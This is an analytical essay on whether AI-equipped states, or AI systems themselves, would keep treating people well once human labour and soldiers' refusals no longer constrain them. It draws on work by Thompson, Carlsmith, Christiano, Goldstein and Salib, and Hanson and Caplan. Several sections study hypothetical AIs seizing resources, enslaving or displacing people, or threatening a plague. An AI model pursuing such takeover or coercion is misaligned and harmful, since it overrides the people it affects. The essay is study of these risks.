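A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs people willing to do it, but their refusal can stop him only if he has nobody else to send. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. Two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

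*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that automation would remove the check that police and soldiers provide when they can refuse orders, as well as one reason governments avoid harming the groups they recruit from. Suppose an operation needs 20 officers to agree and each has a 10% chance of refusing. It then goes ahead only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If machines reduce the number of officers needed to two, it goes ahead 81% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real officers influence one another. A ruler can also find two loyal officers much more easily than twenty.

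People can lose their power to refuse before machines replace them entirely. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking information. If the officers' account is accurate, people still formally approved the strikes but had little time to object.

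Automated forces would still need engineers and operators, who could demand a great deal, as the mamluks did. Their bargaining power might restrain a ruler, but it would protect them much better than anyone else. Von Knebel also considers whether autonomous weapons might spread to rebels and other groups within two decades, so that governments would again have to fear their people. Guns have not reliably made governments fear their people. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but it took NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

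### Work that still needs willing people

AI can also make free workers more valuable. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff solve 15% more problems an hour on average, and that beginners gained the most. When workers are more productive, employers lose more if one leaves. But if a tool makes beginners nearly as good as experts, employers can also replace experts more easily.

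Whether higher productivity from AI favours good treatment depends on who can use the tools. Suppose AI raises a free worker's output in the illustration from 100 to 150 and pay from 60 to 90. The employer keeps 60, more than the 50 from coercion with cheap guards. But if the same tool raises a coerced worker's output by half, to 105, coercion leaves the employer 85. AI therefore favours good treatment only in work where people have to use it with initiative and good faith, or where captives could use it to escape or sabotage the business.

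People may prefer a human for some jobs, such as teaching their children or nursing their parents. Restrepo doubts this preference would survive if an AI doctor were much better at saving lives, but thinks socially intensive work could last because it takes so much compute to replicate. Such jobs would protect only the people who do them, just as the need for skilled pick-men at Potosí did not help the men who carried the ore.

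### Frightened officials and frightened data

Coercive rulers also suffer from bad information. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials were afraid to admit failure and reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state then took grain based on these reports, and villages starved. AI could solve this kind of problem, for example by estimating harvests from satellite photos instead of officials' reports. Von Knebel argues that processing huge amounts of information centrally could turn one of dictatorship's main weaknesses into an advantage.

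In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes AI less accurate at spotting dissent, because frightened people hide their views and the AI learns from what they write. Yang's tests with Chinese censorship data support this, but they also suggest that data from freer societies can partly make up for what is missing. A dictatorship may therefore predict its people's behaviour better if they, or people like them, can speak freely elsewhere.

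Rulers can also make AI less useful to themselves by censoring it. Russia now supports AI models only if they respect state-defined "traditional values", according to the Human Rights Foundation. An official who asks such a model whether a policy is failing may get the answer the Kremlin wants to hear. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, but he would then have to trust whoever ran it.

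### Tools for organising and leaving

The same technology can help people resist. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* mentions reports that Venezuela may use AI-generated newsreaders to spread disinformation. After the disputed July 2024 election, Venezuelan journalists used their own AI-generated presenters to read the news, so that no reporter had to show their face and risk arrest. AI can also translate leaflets, explain legal rights and help a small group do work that once took a large organisation.

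In Gehlbach's model, citizens who cannot leave get nothing unless they can organise. AI tools could make organising possible for them, while surveillance could make it impossible. Governments have an advantage because they can read many people's messages at once and force telephone companies to help them. Citizens outnumber the government, but anyone who acts first risks prison.

AI can help people leave, too. Somebody who speaks only Tigrinya can now use it to read a German visa form, practise for a job interview and find out which routes are open. But a government with good surveillance can track its critics after they leave. *How AI is powering transnational repression*, a study by the European legal group ECNL, warns that AI makes it easier for states to monitor, profile and target people abroad. Critics with relatives at home are especially vulnerable because the government can punish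 those relatives. Countries that use AI for work that immigrants would otherwise do will also have less reason to admit them.

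## What would competition among AI-equipped powers select for?

An AI-equipped power may not need most of its people, but it will still have rivals. In MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, rivalry removes societies that fall too far behind, so a government that wants to treat its people well must be able to do so without falling too far behind. Writers disagree about whether it could, often because they disagree about whether people will still have anything a power wants.

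### Do markets and democracy need productive people?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would still hold in a far future with AI that can do most human work. They are optimistic, and compare today's pessimists with Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry but did not foresee how markets and elections would deal with them. But nineteenth-century workers could strike, and factories could not run without them, so the comparison is less comforting for workers in that future.

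Markets allocate goods efficiently, which in economics means only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. An economy can be efficient in this sense while people with no money starve. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to prevent this by demanding redistribution, so their case depends mostly on democracy. They consider five arguments for it.

| Argument for democracy | What it relies on once AI does the work |
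|---|---|
| Many voters together judge better than a few | Voters know things that AI does not |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | Leaders still lose office when they lose elections |
| The vote makes the rich keep their promises to share | People can threaten a revolt |
| Voters can remove bad governments without bloodshed | Elections continue, and losers accept them |
| Groups with different values can compromise | Each group keeps rights or power that others cannot ignore |

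None of these arguments strictly requires voters to be productive. But people's work has long helped secure the conditions in the right-hand column, and it is unclear what would replace that work.

The argument about public goods depends on how many supporters a leader needs to stay in office. Suppose he has $1 billion and can either give it to those supporters or build hospitals worth $500 to every citizen. If he needs 1,000 officers, he can give each of them $1 million, so he won't build the hospitals. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each of them only $200, so hospitals win more support. This is true whatever the voters produce. But a president who cancels an election needs soldiers and officials to go along with it, and if machines do their jobs, he may need only a few dozen supporters.

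The argument about promises depends on the threat of revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the rich can offer to share their wealth, but nobody will trust them to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving people the vote makes the offer believable because the vote is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib admit that the rich would have no such reason to share if revolt became impossible. They reply that cheap and powerful new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to governments, and that AI agents with goals of their own might threaten revolt too. Neither possibility would help ordinary people much, because a government that fears cheap weapons has a strong reason to watch everybody, and AI agents would presumably bargain for themselves.

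*Gradual Disempowerment* compares AI to oil, and Goldstein and Salib dispute this too. They argue that rentier state theory concerns income from abroad that a few people can collect. If citizens own the AI systems, the government has to get taxes from them, and they could shut down production much as workers can strike. But a government that seized a data centre might be able to run it with a handful of engineers, while a seized hospital would still need willing doctors. Goldstein and Salib add that even if one company owned all the AI, voters could take it over and share out the proceeds. That is plausible in a country whose army and courts obey elected governments, as Norway's did when it found oil.

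AI systems might also become voters. If every copy had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could run enough copies to decide the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast and protecting the cap in the constitution.

### Citizens as a cost

*Liberalism Forever* says less about whether a country that shares its wealth could keep up with one that does not. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that it could. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he repeated the argument that states treat people well because they need them, and made a more specific one about protest.

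Most people today are too busy with their jobs to block roads every day. Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of them were out of work and had AI to help them organise, a state that tolerated their protests as it does now would collapse. Governments would also lose a reason to let people move freely, since nobody would need to get to work. States that restricted civil liberties would then have an advantage over those that did not. People living on a fixed amount of public money might not defend one another's rights either, because any gain for one group would reduce another's share.

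A government can also prevent protest by paying people enough, which may cost less than policing them. The Gulf monarchies have done this for their citizens for decades without granting them much political power. So Duvenaud gives a better reason to expect people to lose their freedom than to lose their income, at least while supporting them is cheap.

### Thompson's four restraints

Thompson considers a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and that no protest could sway. It wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or take it.

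In the mildest case, a government can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI then trades rather than steals, as long as punishing it would harm people less than tolerating the theft. A harsh penalty deters nobody if the government would obviously rather tolerate the theft than impose it.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can flee to one that takes less. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have fled, and *T* what it gets every year if it takes only enough that they stay. If it values next year's income at *δ* times this year's, restraint pays when

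*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the AI holds back if *δ* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. If only a few people can leave, *s* rises to 25 and *δ* has to be at least 0.93.

Even if nobody can flee, the AI has the same reason as the settled bandit to tax people instead of plundering them. The same inequality applies, where *s* is the little that people would produce after losing everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it does not age. He accepts that it might enslave people, but thinks it would give them health care and education if these raised output enough.

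The last model removes even this long-term stake, so the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance to get more. Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He says people are worse off here than under an AI that taxes them, but in the model's solution they get the full gains from ordinary trade, which is the best they can do.

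That surprising result comes from leaving out forced labour. The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist, but it could set a quota and punish anyone who missed it, as Leopold's companies did with rubber. Enforcing a quota would have been difficult for travelling bandits, but not for an AI that could watch everyone.

All four restraints assume that people produce something the AI wants. Thompson defends this by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at making zinc, it may have more valuable things to do, so it gains by leaving the zinc to people. But people also take up land and energy that machines could use. Suppose people yield 30 a year in tax, while machines on the same land would yield 40 after a one-off cost of 100. For an AI with *δ* = 0.95, the extra 10 a year is worth 10/0.05 = 200, so it replaces the people. An AI with *δ* = 0.5 values the extra income at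 only 20 and leaves them alone. Patience therefore protects people only as long as they are the best use of the land and energy they take up.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds in a formal model that competition among AIs raises the share that people receive. But however many AIs there are, the value of people's cooperation falls to zero as the AIs stop depending on them. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that wanted nothing they made to stop harming them, for instance by polluting less, but they would still need something to pay with.

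### Races and handicaps

People who produce nothing could still be safe if powerful competitors cared about them. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes that people will eventually be unable to compete as workers, and asks whether good values could compete without them. AI could serve people's values by competing on their behalf, much as a hired guard serves parents' values by protecting their children.

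According to Carlsmith, people often confuse two problems with competition. In some contests, everyone ends up worse off than necessary, as when an arms race leaves both sides with more weapons than they wanted. In others, good values are a handicap, because a less scrupulous competitor will do profitable things that a decent one refuses to.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a race that hurts every firm in it. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but the workers it lays off buy less from every firm. Suppose ten firms can each save 5 by automating, and each firm that automates reduces total sales by 8, spread equally across all ten. A firm that automates saves 5 and loses only 0.8 of its own sales, so it automates regardless of what the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 5 but loses 8. All ten would therefore gain from a law against automating, but a voluntary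 agreement would fail because each firm would break it. A monopolist would bear the full loss of 8 and would not automate, which helps explain why the paper finds the problem worst in industries with many competing firms. The model covers one sector and one period, and the problem depends on laid-off workers losing income that nobody replaces.

An agreement is much harder to reach if one side likes the contest. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and nobody could offer it anything that would persuade it to slow down.

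The hopeful reply is that decent competitors can copy whatever works. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%, people could form 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and gain influence in the same ways as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99%.

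Christiano thinks this is only roughly true, and several of the exceptions come from having people to look after. An AI that does not care about people can threaten to release a plague, but people cannot make the same threat against it. People also want to spend on the present. If they put a tenth of their resources into long-term influence and the AI puts in everything, an AI that starts with a 1% share ends up with about 9% (1/(1 + 9.9)). Christiano regards this as a one-time gain, and notes that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that an AI that has to go along with its users' mistakes will do worse than one that does not.

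Slavery shows how copying can fail. Free farmers in the 1850s could plant the same cotton as the planters, but they could not copy their use of the whip without becoming slave owners themselves. Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal countries over the last hundred years proves much, because that period covers a small sample of the political systems that could exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits peaceful competition with much of human progress, but warns that a period of explosive growth could favour "the least morally conscientious actors".

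These warnings include no estimate of how large the handicap would be. Its size depends on how much a power gains from ruthlessness. Two economists have argued in detail about that gain in the case where the workers are software.

### Would emulated workers be slaves?

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a hypothetical economy run by "ems", software that reproduces particular human brains. Ems are cheap to copy, so their wages fall close to the cost of running them. Hanson saw no reason to expect most ems to be slaves, but Bryan Caplan, his fellow economist at George Mason University, thought a large majority effectively would be. Hanson wrote in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that they both agree competition would select for the most productive workers and ways of organising them.

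Caplan's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* asks why owners would not copy humble workaholics and threaten them with pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, so it probably does not work well there. Caplan replied that they avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution was a powerful motive for Stalin's nuclear scientists. Fear was not their only motive, since the state also gave them houses, cars and large prizes when the bomb worked.

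Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery*. Much like Fenoaltea, he concluded that full control backed by pain suits simple work but not complex jobs, which most ems would have. The only modern trends he found that favour slavery were easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. The review was hasty, and Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of its statements were wrong. For example, Hanson wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but they were nearly 40% of the population of the states that formed the Confederacy.

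Caplan (2016) argued that, apart from law and morality, a selfish owner's only reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability. Copying would remove that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em (an emulated human mind), give them life-or-death incentives and see how much they achieved. He could then threaten every other copy with pain for doing any less. Dari-Mattiacci similarly argued that Roman masters relied on rewards because they often punished the wrong people. If Fenoaltea is right that fear itself spoils careful work, the extra information would help the owner much less.

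The test also works only if tasks stay much the same. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan's post that ems think so fast that they would work for three or four subjective years between daily inspections. Owners could use other ems as inspectors, but would then have to motivate the inspectors.

Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about docility. Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers valued it, and argued that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. But in his own summary of slave prices in the American South, buyers paid more for someone sold with a guarantee against running away. Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner does not have to spend resources frightening them. An obedient worker can therefore be worth more to an owner than a rebellious one who is slightly more productive.

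The strongest objection to Caplan is that ems' wages would be so low that enslaving them would save owners very little. If a free em costs 100 to run and earns 101, enslaving it saves the owner at most 1. The cost of guarding it, or a drop of about 1% in its output, would cancel that saving. One commenter on Hanson's post made this point with Domar's theory, in which landowners have no reason to keep serfs if free workers are so plentiful that they earn barely enough to live on. Slavery might therefore be rare among ems, but only because free ems would cost almost as little as enslaved ones.

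It is also unclear what good treatment would mean for ems. If it means terms that people would accept when free to leave, an owner can meet the standard by copying someone who would accept almost anything. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and he thinks that enslaving them would harm nobody if they weren't.

Ordinary people in this world would be retired and living on their investments. Hanson thinks ems would hesitate to take this property because doing so would undermine the laws that protected their own. Caplan replied that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. He estimated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing the property, the risk would be around 40% a year. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39), each with the same chance of seizing the property no matter how many earlier generations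 had left it alone. A law that had survived fifty generations would probably be safer than a new one, so the real risk might be much lower.

### What good treatment would cost

People without jobs or investments would depend on a power that chose to support them. Suppose the power reinvests everything it does not spend on them, and its output *Y* would grow at a rate *g* if it spent nothing. If it spends a fixed amount *c* a year, its output grows by *g*(*Y* − *c*) a year and after *t* years reaches

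*Y* = *c* + (*Y*₀ − *c*)eᵍᵗ

A rival that starts at the same size and spends nothing reaches *Y*₀eᵍᵗ. The ratio of the power's output to the rival's approaches 1 − *c*/*Y*₀, so a power whose spending equals 10% of its output at the start never falls more than 10% behind. But if it promises people 10% of output for ever, its growth rate falls to 0.9*g* and the gap keeps widening. The table shows the power's output after 50 years as a percentage of the rival's.

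| What the power spends on people | Rival grows at 3% a year | Rival grows at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of output every year | 99% | 86% |
| 10% of output every year | 86% | 22% |
| A fixed amount, equal to 10% of output at the start | 92% | 90% |

Guaranteeing people a fixed standard of living therefore costs fairly little even when growth is very fast, but giving them a constant share of a fast-growing economy costs much more. The table probably exaggerates both costs, because a ruler who neglects ordinary people is unlikely to reinvest all the savings and may spend a good deal on palaces and loyal officers.

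Duvenaud expects the cost to stay low until the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. An acre that houses one family might then run millions of digital minds, and using it for people might look selfish. Even a modest standard of living would then cost more and more, as in the first two rows. But growth would presumably have slowed by then, which would make the cost easier to bear.

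### Defence and binding agreements

How far a power can fall behind and still survive also depends on what its rivals can do about it. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines this, and defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition leads the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Its main historical example is the spread of farming. Assadi thinks a world government, strong agreements among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future.

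If nothing else could prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three will be missing. To put that chance below 5%, someone has to think each one is about 63% likely even if the others fail (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), or be more confident about some and less about others. Assadi gives no estimate. The calculation also doesn't measure how well people would live, because competition could happen to favour a pleasant outcome that nobody chose.

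If defenders had the advantage, a power could spend heavily on its people without fear of conquest, but cruel governments could also survive, as North Korea's has with the help of nuclear weapons. The advantage might not last. Assadi notes that a nuclear power might be able to conquer the world if it alone learned to block missiles. People who discuss the distant future often tell Carlsmith that defenders will have the advantage in space, and one reader of his talk put the chance at about 80%, though no interstellar war has tested this prediction.

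Agreements can work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. They watched one another, so they needed no police. States find this harder because they often hide their strength and have no courts that can hold them to a promise. Assadi suggests that technology could help with the secrecy, for instance if reliable lie detectors let leaders show they meant what they said.

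An agreement on how to treat people would be easier to check than one on weapons if people were free to speak, because millions of them would know whether their government was paying them. Other powers would also need a reason to punish a government that harmed only its own citizens. Britain was able to suppress the slave trade largely because its navy could stop other countries' ships, and few campaigners for better treatment have had the backing of such a navy.

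Powers that all care a little about people may still each leave the expense of helping them to the others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds this among AIs, where each prefers that another pay. If the more generous powers also grow more slowly, selection will reduce their influence even though no power's values have changed. A binding agreement to share the expense would deal with both problems.

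Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition. Someone would have to decide which values were too dangerous to allow and stop anyone from acting on them, and Carlsmith worries that an organisation with that much control could become a tyranny or stop the world from learning anything new.

### A single dominant power

One power might also win outright. Assadi recalls that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today to perhaps 95%. If that country outgrew everyone else by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 75%. That might still be enough to dominate the others, unless they had nuclear weapons or began accelerating soon afterwards.

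Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic power over the whole world. They do not see how one would emerge from democracies, which divide power on purpose. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but AI could make growth much more uneven than it has ever been, and a dictatorship might gain that power first.

Selection between powers would then stop, and the winner's values would largely decide how people lived. With no rival to fear, the winner would need only a little goodwill to keep everyone in comfort. If it had none, people would have nowhere better to go and nobody abroad to help them. Thompson's argument about a ruler's own stake would still apply only if the winner wanted what people produced, and even Mao's need for what China's peasants produced did not protect them from him.

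Anyone who wants to put a well-meaning group in charge has to be very sure of its values and of its ability to keep them after it wins. Goldstein and Salib use invented numbers to compare a group that has a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible future with a democracy that would certainly achieve 45% of it. The group's plan is worth 10% on average, and would need a 90% chance of success to match the democracy.

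People would still compete for office inside a dominant power, and that power could still split apart. In the past, a ruler's death also gave people a chance of better treatment, as Stalin's did for the Gulag's prisoners. AI systems do not age, and Assadi notes that their owners might be able to reset them if their goals began to drift. A ruler who left them in charge could therefore keep his policies in force long after his death.
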